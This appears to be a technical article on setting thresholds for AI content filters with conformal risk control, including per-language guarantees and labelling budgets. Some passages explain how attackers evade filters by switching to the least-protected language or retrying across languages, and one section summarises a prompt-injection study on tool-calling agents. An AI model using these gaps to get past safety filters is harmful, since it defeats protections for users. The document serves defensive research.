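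These figures rest on very few harmless tweets and on doubtful labels. In one dataset, annotators had marked 98% of the dialect tweets as toxic, which left about 13 harmless ones in the test set. A second test set had about 17. In either dataset, one tweet changes the false-alarm rate by six to eight points. Halevy and colleagues read the 17 dialect tweets that their own system had misjudged and thought the annotators were wrong about six of them. With labels like these, a low miss rate mainly shows that the classifier agrees with the annotators.

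A single score for a language can also hide poor results for other dialects. HaloGuard's results have one entry for Arabic, whose spoken forms differ widely between countries, so a good overall score doesn't rule out a bad one for Moroccan Arabic. Some filters also do poorly when a message mixes languages, which is known as code-switching. On a set of mixed-language attacks, Bansal and Mishra measured an F1 of 53.1 for the guard model DuoGuard and 92.5 for their own larger model.

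People who speak the same language may also be subject to different definitions of harm. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 17 regulatory sources, writing the rules and examples directly in each language instead of translating them. Its 13 settings include both French and Canadian French. If an operator applies different rules in France and Quebec, the same output can be harmful in one place and harmless in the other, so the two places need separate groups.

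### What makes a group usable

The operator has to fix the groups before looking at the calibration results, because some groups can look bad by chance. If there are 20 groups with 100 harmful examples each, and the filter's true miss rate is 5% in all of them, there is a 44% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 10% or more. An operator who singles out that group for special treatment, or merges groups because their results look alike, is using the same calibration examples to choose the groups and to set their thresholds. The operator can explore one set of labelled data for weak spots, as long as they then use fresh data to set the thresholds.

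A group should also differ from the others in how the filter scores its harmful outputs. If harmful outputs have the same score distribution in two groups, one shared threshold gives both the same miss rate, and splitting them uses up labelled examples without improving safety. A higher rate of harmful requests in one group, or a generating model that complies more often there, is a reason to split only if the harmful outputs also score differently.

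By this test, the kind of conversation can matter more than the language. The English version of HaloGuard missed 6.4% of harmful responses in an English benchmark made up of replies to innocent prompts that sound dangerous. It missed 30.1% in another English benchmark, which includes adversarial prompts. That gap is wider than the multilingual version's gap between English and Hindi. An operator with a limited labelling budget might gain more from separating legal, medical and chemistry conversations, or from separating ordinary chat from coding, than from adding a seventh language.

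The filter must identify an output's group before deciding whether to block it. "Outputs produced by a jailbreak" would be a very good group by the score test, but a filter that could reliably recognise such outputs would block them on that basis alone. Grouping outputs by product is much easier, because the operator always knows whether a request came through a children's tutoring app or a developer's interface.

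Finally, the group needs enough harmful examples, with good enough labels. The Nyanja test in UbuntuGuard had 39 dialogues, perhaps 20 of which broke the rules. By the counting argument, 20 harmful examples are barely enough to support an average miss rate of 5%, and only if the threshold is set at the lowest score among them. Label quality also varies by group. When Lee, Maurya and colleagues compared AI judges with human raters, agreement was generally lower on Korean material than on the original English, so the same guarantee may protect Korean speakers less.

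### Whose language: the prompt's, the output's or the user's

Output language is the natural first choice for defining groups, because an output filter can identify it directly and the output causes the harm. But many guard models also take the prompt as input, and the prompt can affect the score. In an early version of HaloGuard, scores depended little on the response. Given a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt, it flagged the harmful one but not the safe one in just 13.9% of pairs. With a filter like that, an English answer to a Yoruba question might score differently from the same answer to an English question.

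Grouping by both prompt and output language deals with this, but six of each make 36 combinations, most of them rare. Using one group for each language when the prompt and output match, plus a single group for all mismatches, reduces the number to seven. The language of the filter's own instructions also matters. In UbuntuGuard, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.5 with English rules and 52.0 with translated ones. Because the operator controls that language, it can be changed to improve the filter without adding another group.

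Grouping by attributes of the user, such as age, region or ethnicity, can capture differences that the text doesn't show. For example, the operator may define harm differently for a fourteen-year-old and an adult who write alike. But the operator needs the attribute for every live user and every calibration example. European data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and many users would rather not give such data to a chatbot. Guessing the attribute from a person's writing doesn't avoid the problem. Halevy and colleagues note that dialect can stand in for race when users don't report it, so an operator who uses a dialect detector to pick thresholds is, in effect, also guessing users' race.

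Operators can reduce the intrusion by grouping on the text alone and discarding the group label once the filter has decided. They can also use broad settings that users choose, such as country or a teenage account. Users may choose inaccurately, so the guarantee covers the people who chose a setting, not necessarily the people it describes.

### When the detector gets the language wrong

In practice, the filter uses a language detector to assign outputs to groups, so its groups are "outputs the detector labels as Ewe" and "outputs the detector labels as English". The per-group guarantee can hold for these groups if the operator used the same detector to group the calibration examples. If people grouped the calibration examples by true language instead, the calibration and live examples in each group would be selected differently, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

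Even when the guarantee holds for the detector's groups, it may fail for the people the operator had in mind. Suppose the detector correctly identifies 90% of harmful Ewe outputs, and the filter misses 5% of those. It mistakes the other 10% for English, where the threshold suits English scores, and the filter misses 60% of them. The true miss rate for Ewe is then

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 10.5\%,$$

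twice the promised limit. The results for the detector's groups would not reveal this. If the stray Ewe outputs make up 1% of the harmful outputs that the detector calls English, they add only 0.6 points to the miss rate there. To find the problem, someone who knows Ewe has to check the language of a sample of outputs.

Halevy and colleagues encountered a version of this error. Their system sent a flagged tweet to a specialised classifier if a dialect model gave it at least a 60% probability of being African American English. The dialect model misidentified two tweets that were abusive towards Black people as African American English, and the specialised classifier cleared both, although the general classifier had correctly flagged them. The stricter 80% cut-off used by the dialect model's creators would have kept both tweets with the general classifier, but it would also have sent fewer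 genuine dialect tweets to the specialised one.

A detector is most likely to make mistakes on short or mixed-language outputs. An operator can put uncertain cases in a separate group, with its own threshold calibrated on outputs for which the detector's confidence was equally low. Other methods extend this approach to groups that overlap or that the filter can only infer.

### Anyone can move to the weakest group

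Anyone can ask a chatbot to answer in Hindi and paste the reply into a translator, whatever their first language. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can therefore use the language with the weakest protection, which is the one with the largest value of $q_g \times m_g$ among all those the model can write. This means that weak protection in a language with few speakers puts everyone at risk.

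Switching also changes the mix of languages, which can break a marginal guarantee. HaloGuard misses 4.6% of harmful outputs in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If 95% of harmful outputs are in English and the rest are in Hindi, the overall miss rate is 5.5%. If users learn about this gap and the Hindi share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 13.4% without any change to the filter. Per-language thresholds keep their guarantees after such a shift only if the distribution of harmful outputs within each language stays the same.

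The users in a language group may change. People who switch to Hindi to get past the filter make different requests from those of ordinary Hindi speakers, and these are often machine-translated. If the calibration set contains only harmful outputs from native speakers' conversations, harmful outputs from the newcomers' conversations are not exchangeable with it. To prepare for this, the operator can include translated attacks in the calibration set for every language. In the Korean experiment, results for plain requests and elaborate jailbreaks changed in opposite directions for open models, which suggests including both.

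The list of groups must also cover every output, including those in languages not named on it. A group for "everything else" would cover them, but its guarantee is again an average, over the mix of languages in the calibration set, and an attacker can look for the language in that group with the highest miss rate. The operator could instead have the model reply only in listed languages, which is safer but excludes people who speak none of them.

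People can change some user attributes more easily than others. Anyone can claim to be a nurse to get a more lenient threshold, but a verified hospital account is harder to obtain. Giving a group a more lenient threshold than other groups is safest when membership is hard to fake.

Even if every group has the same miss-rate limit, an attacker can still try each group in turn. If the filter misses 5% of harmful outputs in each of six languages, and the misses are independent, someone who gets the model to produce one harmful output in each language has a 26% chance of getting at least one past the filter. A limit on repeated attempts has to include all of an account's attempts across languages, because a threshold applied to one output at a time doesn't account for earlier ones.

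## Setting the threshold, first for everyone and then for each group

After deciding what to promise and which groups to cover, the operator must choose the score at which the filter starts blocking. Suppose a company's chatbot works in three languages, and its labellers have collected 2,000 harmful outputs in language A, 200 in B and 15 in C. The company wants a miss rate of at most 5%. It can pool all 2,215 examples and choose one threshold, or it can choose a threshold for each language. The choice greatly affects how well speakers of B and C are protected, even though the calculation is the same.

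### The rule for one shared threshold

Let $M(t)$ be the number of the $n$ labelled harmful outputs that score below a threshold $t$. These are the ones the filter would miss. Under conformal risk control, the operator chooses the highest $t$ for which

$$\frac{M(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With the three languages pooled, $n+1$ is 2,216, and 5% of that is 110.8. The number of misses plus one cannot exceed 110.8, so the operator can allow at most 109 misses. The operator sorts the 2,215 scores and sets the threshold at the 110th lowest, so that 109 outputs fall below it.

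Adding one to both the miss count and the example count matters most when examples are few. With 20 examples, an operator who skipped this correction would accept one miss, because one in 20 is 5%, and would set the threshold at the second-lowest score. The next harmful output would then have a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5%, of scoring below the threshold. With the correction, the operator must set the threshold at the lowest score, and the chance falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

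For graded losses, the operator uses the total loss instead of the number of misses, and adds $B$, the largest loss any output could cause, instead of 1. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) warn against using the largest loss in the calibration set for $B$. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, $B$ is 10 even if the worst labelled example was a 7.

### Why the rule works

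The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues takes four steps, given here for misses:

1. Add the unseen example. Imagine that the operator already knew the score of the next harmful output, which makes $n+1$ scores. Let $t^*$ be the highest threshold at which at most a share $\alpha$ of these $n+1$ outputs would be misses.
2. Use exchangeability. The value of $t^*$ depends on the $n+1$ scores but not on their order, and the next output is equally likely to be any of them. Its chance of scoring below $t^*$ is therefore the share of scores below $t^*$, which is at most $\alpha$.
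3. Allow for the missing score. The operator doesn't know the next score, so the rule counts that output as a miss in advance. A threshold that passes this stricter test would also pass the test in step 1, so the operator's threshold is never higher than $t^*$.
4. Use monotonicity. Lowering a threshold never creates a miss. The chance of a miss at the operator's threshold is thus no greater than at $t^*$, where it is at most $\alpha$.

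If no threshold passes the test, the filter blocks everything. It then misses nothing, so the guarantee still holds.

### How close the miss rate comes to the limit

A rule could also keep such a promise by being far too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that theirs is not, as long as the examples are independent and no particular threshold has a positive chance of coinciding with a jump in the loss. The average loss is then at least

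$$\alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1}.$$

They also construct a loss that comes arbitrarily close to this lower limit, so no smaller gap can be guaranteed in general. For yes/no misses, the gap is at most $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.05 percentage points in the pooled example. If all scores in that example differ, the average miss rate is exactly 110/2,216, or 4.96%.

Tied scores weaken this result. Suppose that of the 200 harmful outputs in language B, six score 0.1, twenty score 0.2 and the rest score 0.3 or more. With 200 examples the rule allows nine misses. A threshold of 0.2 misses six, but the next threshold, 0.3, misses 26. The operator must use 0.2, leaving three allowed misses unused. Aldirawi and Guo show that if up to $m$ outputs can share a score, the average miss rate is at most $(m+1)/(n+1)$ below the target. With 20 ties among 200 examples, this bound is 10.4 percentage points, which is more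 than the 5% target, so it no longer limits how overcautious the filter can be.

Language models' scores can be this coarse. They were in the email study by Bista and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways of recalibrating probabilities, worked no differently from a raw threshold. Rescaling can't separate outputs that have the same score. Adding a tiny random number to every score would separate them, but then the filter might block one copy of a text and pass another.

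### When a stricter threshold can make things worse

Step 4 of the proof fails for a loss that sometimes rises as the threshold falls. The rule can then go wrong by almost any amount, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show with an artificial example. Suppose that at each of a huge number of thresholds, every output independently has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 1. At most thresholds, about 90% of the calibration examples will cause a loss, but with enough thresholds, some will look safe by luck. The operator picks one of those, and the next output still has a 90% chance of causing a loss. A monotone loss rules out isolated lucky thresholds, because every stricter threshold must look at least as safe.

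Content filters can run into the problem in two ways. The first is when the operator limits the share of passed outputs that are harmful. If 5 of 100 passed outputs are harmful and a lower threshold blocks 20 of the harmless ones, the share rises from 5% to 6.25%, although no more harmful outputs get through. The second is when a weaker model answers in place of a blocked output. If the operator counts harm in whatever reaches the user, blocking a harmless answer can increase the loss, because the replacement may be harmful.

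One remedy is to replace each example's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but is very conservative unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any single example. If removing one example hardly changes the resulting loss, the guarantee holds with a small margin added to the target. For monotone losses the margin is zero. For the error rate among accepted answers, it depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is removed. With about 2,000 examples, a 5% target and a largest move of five places on average, the margin is about half a percentage point.

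Without such structure, the guarantee is much weaker. The bound in the same paper covers any loss between 0 and 1 that falls to 0 at the strictest setting. With 2,000 independent examples and 101 candidate thresholds, it allows the average loss to exceed its target by 5.4 points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess above the target. Operators who can state the guarantee as a miss rate among harmful outputs avoid this problem.

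### A threshold with a stated confidence

For a high-probability guarantee, the operator replaces the added ones with a confidence bound. Suppose the filter misses $k$ of $n$ harmful examples at some fixed threshold. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, $U(k,n;\delta)$, is the true miss rate at which a sample with $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly $\delta$. It comes directly from the binomial distribution, so it is valid at any sample size, but it requires independent examples, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The operator chooses the highest threshold for which

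$$U\big(M(t),\,n;\,\delta\big) \le \alpha.$$

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists values of this bound at 90% confidence. Five failures in 200 give an upper bound of 4.6%, and ten give 7.6%. So an operator with 200 examples and a 5% limit can accept five misses, compared with nine under the average guarantee. With the pooled 2,215 examples, the operator can accept 97 misses, compared with 109 under the average guarantee.

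The operator has tried many thresholds on the same data, which would normally call for a further correction. A proof in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the study of AI systems that call outside tools, shows why this rule doesn't need one. The proof uses the threshold at which the true miss rate first exceeds $\alpha$. This boundary depends on the filter and its users, not on the calibration sample. A threshold that is too high lies at or above the boundary, so at least as many calibration examples score below it as below the boundary. If that threshold passes the test, the boundary must pass too. The operator can therefore choose too high a threshold only when an unlucky sample lets the boundary pass, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

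The argument depends on thresholds having an order. Some guardrails return only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to set a threshold on. For these, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the written instructions instead. In the simpler of its methods, an optimiser writes a pool of candidate instructions for a general-purpose model. The method counts each candidate's misses on malicious examples only, keeps the candidates whose Clopper–Pearson bound is within the limit, and chooses the one that passes the most benign requests. Instructions have no natural order from strict to lenient, so the method divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates (a Bonferroni correction). On four datasets of attacks such as prompt injection, the chosen instructions stayed within the limit on held-out tests.

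### What a pooled threshold can hide

The pooled threshold allows 109 misses in any mix of languages. If the filter performs poorly on C and gives all 15 harmful outputs in C low scores, it can miss all of them and the threshold still allows 94 misses in A and B.

The general limit is easy to derive. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of harmful outputs and has miss rate $m_g$, the overall miss rate is the sum of $p_g m_g$ over all groups. None of the terms is negative, so an overall rate of at most $\alpha$ implies only that

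$$m_g \le \frac{\alpha}{p_g}.$$

A group reaches this ceiling when all the misses are in that group. If each language makes up the same share of harmful outputs in use as it does of the pool, the overall 5% limit keeps A's miss rate below 5.5% but allows B's to reach 55%. For C the formula gives 738%, so the overall limit does not constrain C's miss rate.

The pooled calibration set is too small to protect C by tightening the overall limit. To keep C's miss rate at or below 5% whatever happens in A and B, an operator would have to hold the overall miss rate to 5% of C's share of the harmful text, or 0.034%. Even a threshold with no misses in the calibration set only guarantees 1/2,216, or 0.045%. A larger set could support the tighter limit, but the filter would then block far more harmless text in A and B for the sake of a language that makes up less than 1% of the harmful text.

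Weighting the groups differently changes how high one group's miss rate can go, but that rate can still exceed the limit on the average. In *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) limit a weighted average of the groups' risks, so that rare groups count for more than their share. With equal weights for A, B and C, a 5% limit on the average would still allow a 15% miss rate in one language if the other two had no misses.

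### A threshold for each language

To protect each language directly, the operator applies the same rule to each language's examples separately. For A, 5% of 2,001 is 100.05, which allows 99 misses. For B, 5% of 201 is 10.05, which allows nine. For C, 5% of 16 is 0.8, but misses plus one is always at least 1, so no threshold passes. The filter then has to block everything in C, including harmless content, unless the operator finds more examples or [merges C with another group](#).

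Suppose the 109 pooled misses consist of 70 in A, 24 in B and 15 in C. The shared threshold is stricter than A needs, so with separate thresholds the operator can raise A's until the filter misses 99 there, which lets through more of A's harmless text. The operator has to lower B's threshold until the filter misses only nine, which cuts B's miss rate in the sample from 12% to 4.5%.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that this procedure works for any list of non-overlapping groups. Their theorem assumes that all the examples, including the next one, are exchangeable, and that the loss is bounded and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Each group $k$ can have its own target $\alpha_k$. If the operator applies the rule to the group's $n_k$ examples, the expected loss on a new example from that group is at most $\alpha_k$, which is the group-conditional guarantee when the loss measures a filter's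 misses.

The proof relies on exchangeability, and picking out one group preserves it within that group. If we deal a shuffled deck and note which positions hold hearts, every order of the hearts is still equally likely. Similarly, suppose we know the language of every example. Swapping two examples in B leaves the list of languages unchanged, and by exchangeability it also leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The examples in B, including a new one, are therefore still exchangeable with each other, and the four-step proof applies to them alone. The theorem also covers groups that depend on the true label, so the same reasoning justifies calibrating on harmful outputs only.

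Aldirawi and Guo tested the method on 2,428 eye images that a classifier had graded for diabetic eye disease. The loss was the distance, in grades, between the true grade and the nearest grade in the method's answer, with a target of 0.1. Calibrating on all patients together gave an average loss of 0.208 in the severe group, about twice the target. Calibrating three groups separately reduced it to 0.036. When they instead used one group per grade, grade 3 had only about 24 calibration images. As with language C, the method defaulted to its most cautious setting, and it did so in all 100 random splits. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify which images the classifier had been trained on, so they treat the results as descriptive.

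A single threshold can also satisfy every language's limit if the operator uses the lowest of the separate thresholds everywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any collection of risks. The filter then doesn't need to detect the language, but it over-blocks every language as it would the most difficult one. In this example, it would have to block everything in all three languages because of C.

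### Each language separately, or all of them at once

A guarantee that holds on average doesn't make it likely that a deployed threshold meets the limit, let alone that several all do. If the examples are independent and the scores are distinct, the chance that the true miss rates in A and B are both at most 5% is 28%. Any excess in A will almost certainly be small, but B's miss rate has about a 10% chance of being above 7%.

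To be 90% sure that every language meets its limit, the operator divides the permitted failure probability among them. If language $g$ fails with probability at most $\delta_g$, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the $\delta_g$. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the failures are related. Since C can't fail while the filter blocks everything in it, A and B can have 5% each. The resulting allowances are:

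| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful outputs | 2,000 | 200 | 15 |
| Highest miss rate possible under a pooled 5% limit | 5.5% | 55% | 100% |
| Misses allowed, average guarantee | 99 | 9 | Block everything |
| Misses allowed, 90% confidence for each language | 87 | 5 | Block everything |
| Misses allowed, 90% confidence for all at once | 83 | 4 | Block everything |

Guaranteeing the limit for two languages at once makes the filter only slightly stricter. With 20 languages of 200 examples each, each language's guarantee can have at most a 0.5% chance of failing, so the number of misses allowed among its 200 examples drops from five to two. The average miss rate is then about 1.5%, and the filter blocks more harmless content than the 5% limit requires.

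The operator can divide $\delta$ unequally among the groups. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* tested a method that used separate data to give a larger share to the groups where it would help most. On held-out data, task success was 3.1 points lower than with an equal split at 90% confidence, and 1.8 points lower at 95%.

Sometimes a group fails its test while the system as a whole passes. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on automated clinical recommendations, tests every candidate policy once overall and once in each subgroup, splitting the failure probability equally over all the tests. If a subgroup fails, the algorithm withholds that subgroup's certificate and reports the overall result. A content filter's operator could publish results the same way, so that speakers of C would know that the overall guarantee doesn't establish anything about their language.

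### A test on AI agents

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* reports the fullest test so far of separate thresholds in AI safety. It groups the fields in a tool call by role, such as destination (which the study calls "target"), credential or command, rather than grouping users. For example, an agent that pays an invoice fills in an account and an amount. An attacker can hide text in an email to make the agent pay the wrong account, which is known as prompt injection. Text from the email may properly influence the body of a reply, but it should never determine where money goes.

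Each field gets a score for how much more it resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's own request. The system allows the field if its score is low enough. The researchers recorded six models under attack on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and replayed the recordings with different thresholds.

Limiting the overall rate failed in the way the dilution formula predicts. On InjecAgent, with a 10% limit over all fields, only 2.9% of fields were both corrupted and allowed, yet the system let through every attacked destination field. On AgentDojo, destinations make up about 12% of fields, so a 1% overall limit could allow errors in about 8% of them. With a 10% overall limit, the study reports violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's destination fields, compared with none under a separate 1% limit for destinations. This comparison overstates the advantage of the separate limit,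 because the 10.5% comes from a single split of the data and the average over 20 splits was 5.0%. The 10% limit is also ten times looser than the 1% limit, even before any dilution.

The number of examples determined which roles could have their own guarantee. Destination fields were common, with 145 to 531 calibration examples per model. With $n$ calibration examples, the lowest limit the rule can certify is $1/(n+1)$. For destination fields this was between 0.2% and 0.7%, so a 1% limit was feasible, and measured violations were between 0% and 0.3%. Credential fields were much rarer, with at most 22 examples in any split. Their lowest certifiable limit averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, where some splits had no credential fields.

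The researchers therefore pooled credentials with destinations and commands. The pooled group could support a 1% limit, and they saw no credential violations. But the guarantee covers only the pool's average, and the dilution formula applies inside the pool too, so they describe credentials as "empirically controlled" rather than certified.

Separate thresholds reduced the usefulness of the agents considerably:

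| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring flagged fields | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on an earlier defence | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

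Rejecting every flagged call cut task completion from 35.1% to 9.9%. Restoring a flagged field to a trusted value recovered much of the loss. The agents didn't run again after an intervention, so both figures are estimates of what they would have achieved.

Some of this downside may come from thresholds stricter than the guarantee required. At a 2% limit, the violation rate for GPT-4o's destination fields averaged 0.0% over 20 splits. With at least 145 examples and no tied scores, the rule should have produced an average above 1%. Tied scores are one possible explanation.

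Most of the benefit came from dividing the fields by role rather than from the conformal calculation. The researchers tested thresholds on eight new combinations of models and attacks without recalibrating. Both fixed and conformal thresholds set for each role stayed within a 2% limit every time, while a single conformal threshold for all roles did so 57.5% of the time. When the researchers recalibrated on the new data, conformal thresholds for each role met the limit 97.5% of the time and fixed ones 89.4%.

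Two differences make the results hard to apply to language groups. The study's main violation rate counts all fields in a role, including those not attacked, so it is not a miss rate. The two rates are close here because 85% to 94% of destination fields were attacked. The paper also describes a version calibrated only on attacked fields, whose violation rate corresponds to a filter's miss rate.

The other difference is that a tool's definition usually makes a field's role clear, but a filter has to infer an output's language or dialect and can get it wrong. The researchers simulated such errors by assigning some fields the wrong role. Destination violations rose to 1.9% with 10% of the roles wrong and to 4.5% with 30% wrong. With a single fixed threshold, the rates were higher, at 4.1% and 9.7%.

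## Counting the labelled examples each group needs

With 15 harmful examples, the operator could not set a useful threshold for language C. Four more would have been enough to keep the miss rate within 5% on average. But an operator who wants 95% confidence that the deployed threshold meets that limit needs at least 59, and if 1% of outputs in C are harmful, finding 59 means reading about 5,900 outputs. Each group needs its own examples, so labelling largely determines how many groups an operator can cover.

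### The floor

Conformal risk control counts the next harmful output as a miss in advance. Even a threshold with no misses among $n$ examples must therefore satisfy $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A group needs at least 19 labelled harmful examples for a 5% limit on its miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the filter has to block everything in the group. The credential fields in the tool-call study had at most 22 examples, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% limit.

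For graded losses the floor is $B/\alpha - 1$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. This explains why Aldirawi and Guo's eye-disease study failed. Their loss could reach 4 and their target was 0.1, so each group needed 39 images, but grade 3 had about 24. In another test they used three quarters of the labelled data to fit their method and the rest to set thresholds, which left the severe group below its floor in 98% of random splits. Examples that an operator uses to train or tune the filter don't count towards the floor.

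### Why a better rule can't lower the floor

Aldirawi and Guo prove that the floor, which they call a support barrier, applies to any rule with a distribution-free guarantee. Suppose another rule uses the 15 scores in C to pick a threshold $t$ that doesn't block everything. Now add a 16th harmful output that scores just below $t$, and put all 16 in random order. The new output comes last one time in 16. When it does, the rule picks $t$ from the original 15 scores and misses the new output. Its miss rate is therefore at least 6.25%, above the 5% limit. A distribution-free guarantee has to hold in this case too, so the rule must block everything.

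The proof covers deterministic rules that ignore the order of the examples, use only the group's own data and choose from a continuous range of thresholds. A random rule can technically meet the limit with 15 examples. The operator could use the lowest of the 15 scores as the threshold four times out of five and otherwise block everything, for an average miss rate of 0.8 × 6.25%, or 5%. But this meets the limit only by averaging a threshold that is too lenient with one that makes the filter unusable.

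Outside information is more useful. The barrier is a worst-case result, and Aldirawi and Guo point out that it doesn't rule out methods that pool groups or use other evidence. If the operator has good reason to think that harmful outputs in C score like those in B, it can pool the 215 examples from the two languages. The guarantee for C then depends on the scores being similar. If they aren't, the operator can promise only an average miss rate over both languages.

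Above the floor, a group's average miss rate can still be below the limit. If all scores differ, the average can only be a multiple of $1/(n+1)$, a restriction that Aldirawi and Guo call rank granularity. With 19 examples and a 5% limit, the average is exactly 5%. With 38, the rule still allows no misses, so the average drops to 1 in 39, or 2.6%, and the filter blocks more harmless outputs than with 19. With 39, the rule allows one miss and the average returns to 5%. An operator with a 5% limit should therefore stop labelling at 19, 39 or 59 examples rather than just before the next of these numbers.

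Tied scores make the steps larger. If up to 20 outputs can share a score, in some cases any rule of this kind must catch every harmful output until the group has 399 examples. Some guard models have even coarser scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that reasons before it answers and gives scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. If more than 5% of a group's harmful outputs score exactly zero, no amount of labelling will give a useful threshold for a 5% miss-rate limit, because the filter must either pass all of those outputs or block everything.

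### How far a single threshold can stray

Reaching the floor secures an average over many possible calibration sets, but the operator has only one. If the examples are independent and the scores continuous, we can calculate how much the true miss rate varies between calibration sets. Replace each score with the share of all harmful outputs that score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold at the $k$-th lowest calibration score has a miss rate equal to the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

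$$\text{miss rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to Vovk's work of 2012. The mean is $\mu = k/(n+1)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(n+2)}$. For a 5% limit:

| Harmful examples | Standard deviation of the true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
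|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 38% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 45% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 49% | Practically 0% |

As the number of labelled examples grows, the chance that the filter's miss rate exceeds the 5% limit rises towards one half, because the average stays near 5% while the distribution becomes narrower and more symmetrical. Larger samples do keep any excess small.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 calibrations in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* and found a close match to the Beta curve. They work on engineering models, where some regions of an aircraft have as little data as a small language group. They also provide software that finds the smallest calibration set for a chosen limit and confidence.

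*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same spread in real data. Kladny and colleagues calibrated a classifier of tissue images many times, allowing a 10% error rate. With ten calibration images, the true error rate exceeded 15% in 19% of calibrations, close to the formula's prediction of $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. With 200 images, it never exceeded 15%. Kladny and colleagues therefore warn hospitals, which calibrate once and then treat many patients, against relying on the average guarantee.

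The formula needs adjusting when scores are as coarse as in the email study by Bista and colleagues, because the true miss rate can then take only a few values. That rate tends to be lower than the Beta distribution predicts, which is safe but causes more over-blocking. Dependent examples cause the opposite problem because they count as fewer separate examples, which makes the miss rate vary more.

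### What confidence costs

To limit the chance of an unlucky threshold, the operator can place it at the lowest calibration score and collect enough examples. The true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ examples falls among the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$ of harmful outputs. The chance of that is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep it at or below $\delta$, the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

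| Limit on the miss rate | Floor, average guarantee | One group, 95% confidence | 20 groups at once, 95% confidence: each group | Total for the 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 117 | 2,340 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,989 | 119,780 |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra examples because the sample size depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. Dividing a $\delta$ of 5% among 20 groups leaves each with 0.25%, but at a 1% limit this only doubles the examples each group needs, from 299 to 597. Each group also needs its own set, so going from one group to 20 multiplies the total by 40, with a factor of 20 from the number of groups and a factor of two from the extra confidence.

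These minimum sizes also make the filter stricter than it needs to be. A threshold at the lowest of 299 scores has an average miss rate of 1 in 300, a third of the 1% limit. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the operator needs 93 examples to allow one miss among them, 124 to allow two and 208 to allow five. The average miss rate rises from 1.7% with 59 examples, which allow no misses, to 2.9% with 208 and 4.2% with 2,000, so the extra labels reduce over-blocking.

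*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared average and high-probability guarantees for monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. The paper mainly limited false alarms rather than misses. On mathematics problems, the threshold with the high-probability guarantee caught fewer wrong answers than the one with the average guarantee, because a more cautious limit on false alarms leads the monitor to flag fewer outputs.

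The choice of confidence bound can matter more than the confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality, a popular general-purpose bound, does not account for how little the losses vary when misses are rare. Even with no misses, it requires $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$ examples. At 95% confidence, that is 600 examples for a 5% limit and 14,979 for a 1% limit. If each example is simply a miss or not, the exact binomial calculation requires only 59 and 299.

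For graded losses, an operator can use bounds that account for how much the losses vary. Kotte compared three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, a bound based on the variance certified 72, and one based on a sequence of bets certified 80.

### From harmful examples to hours of reading

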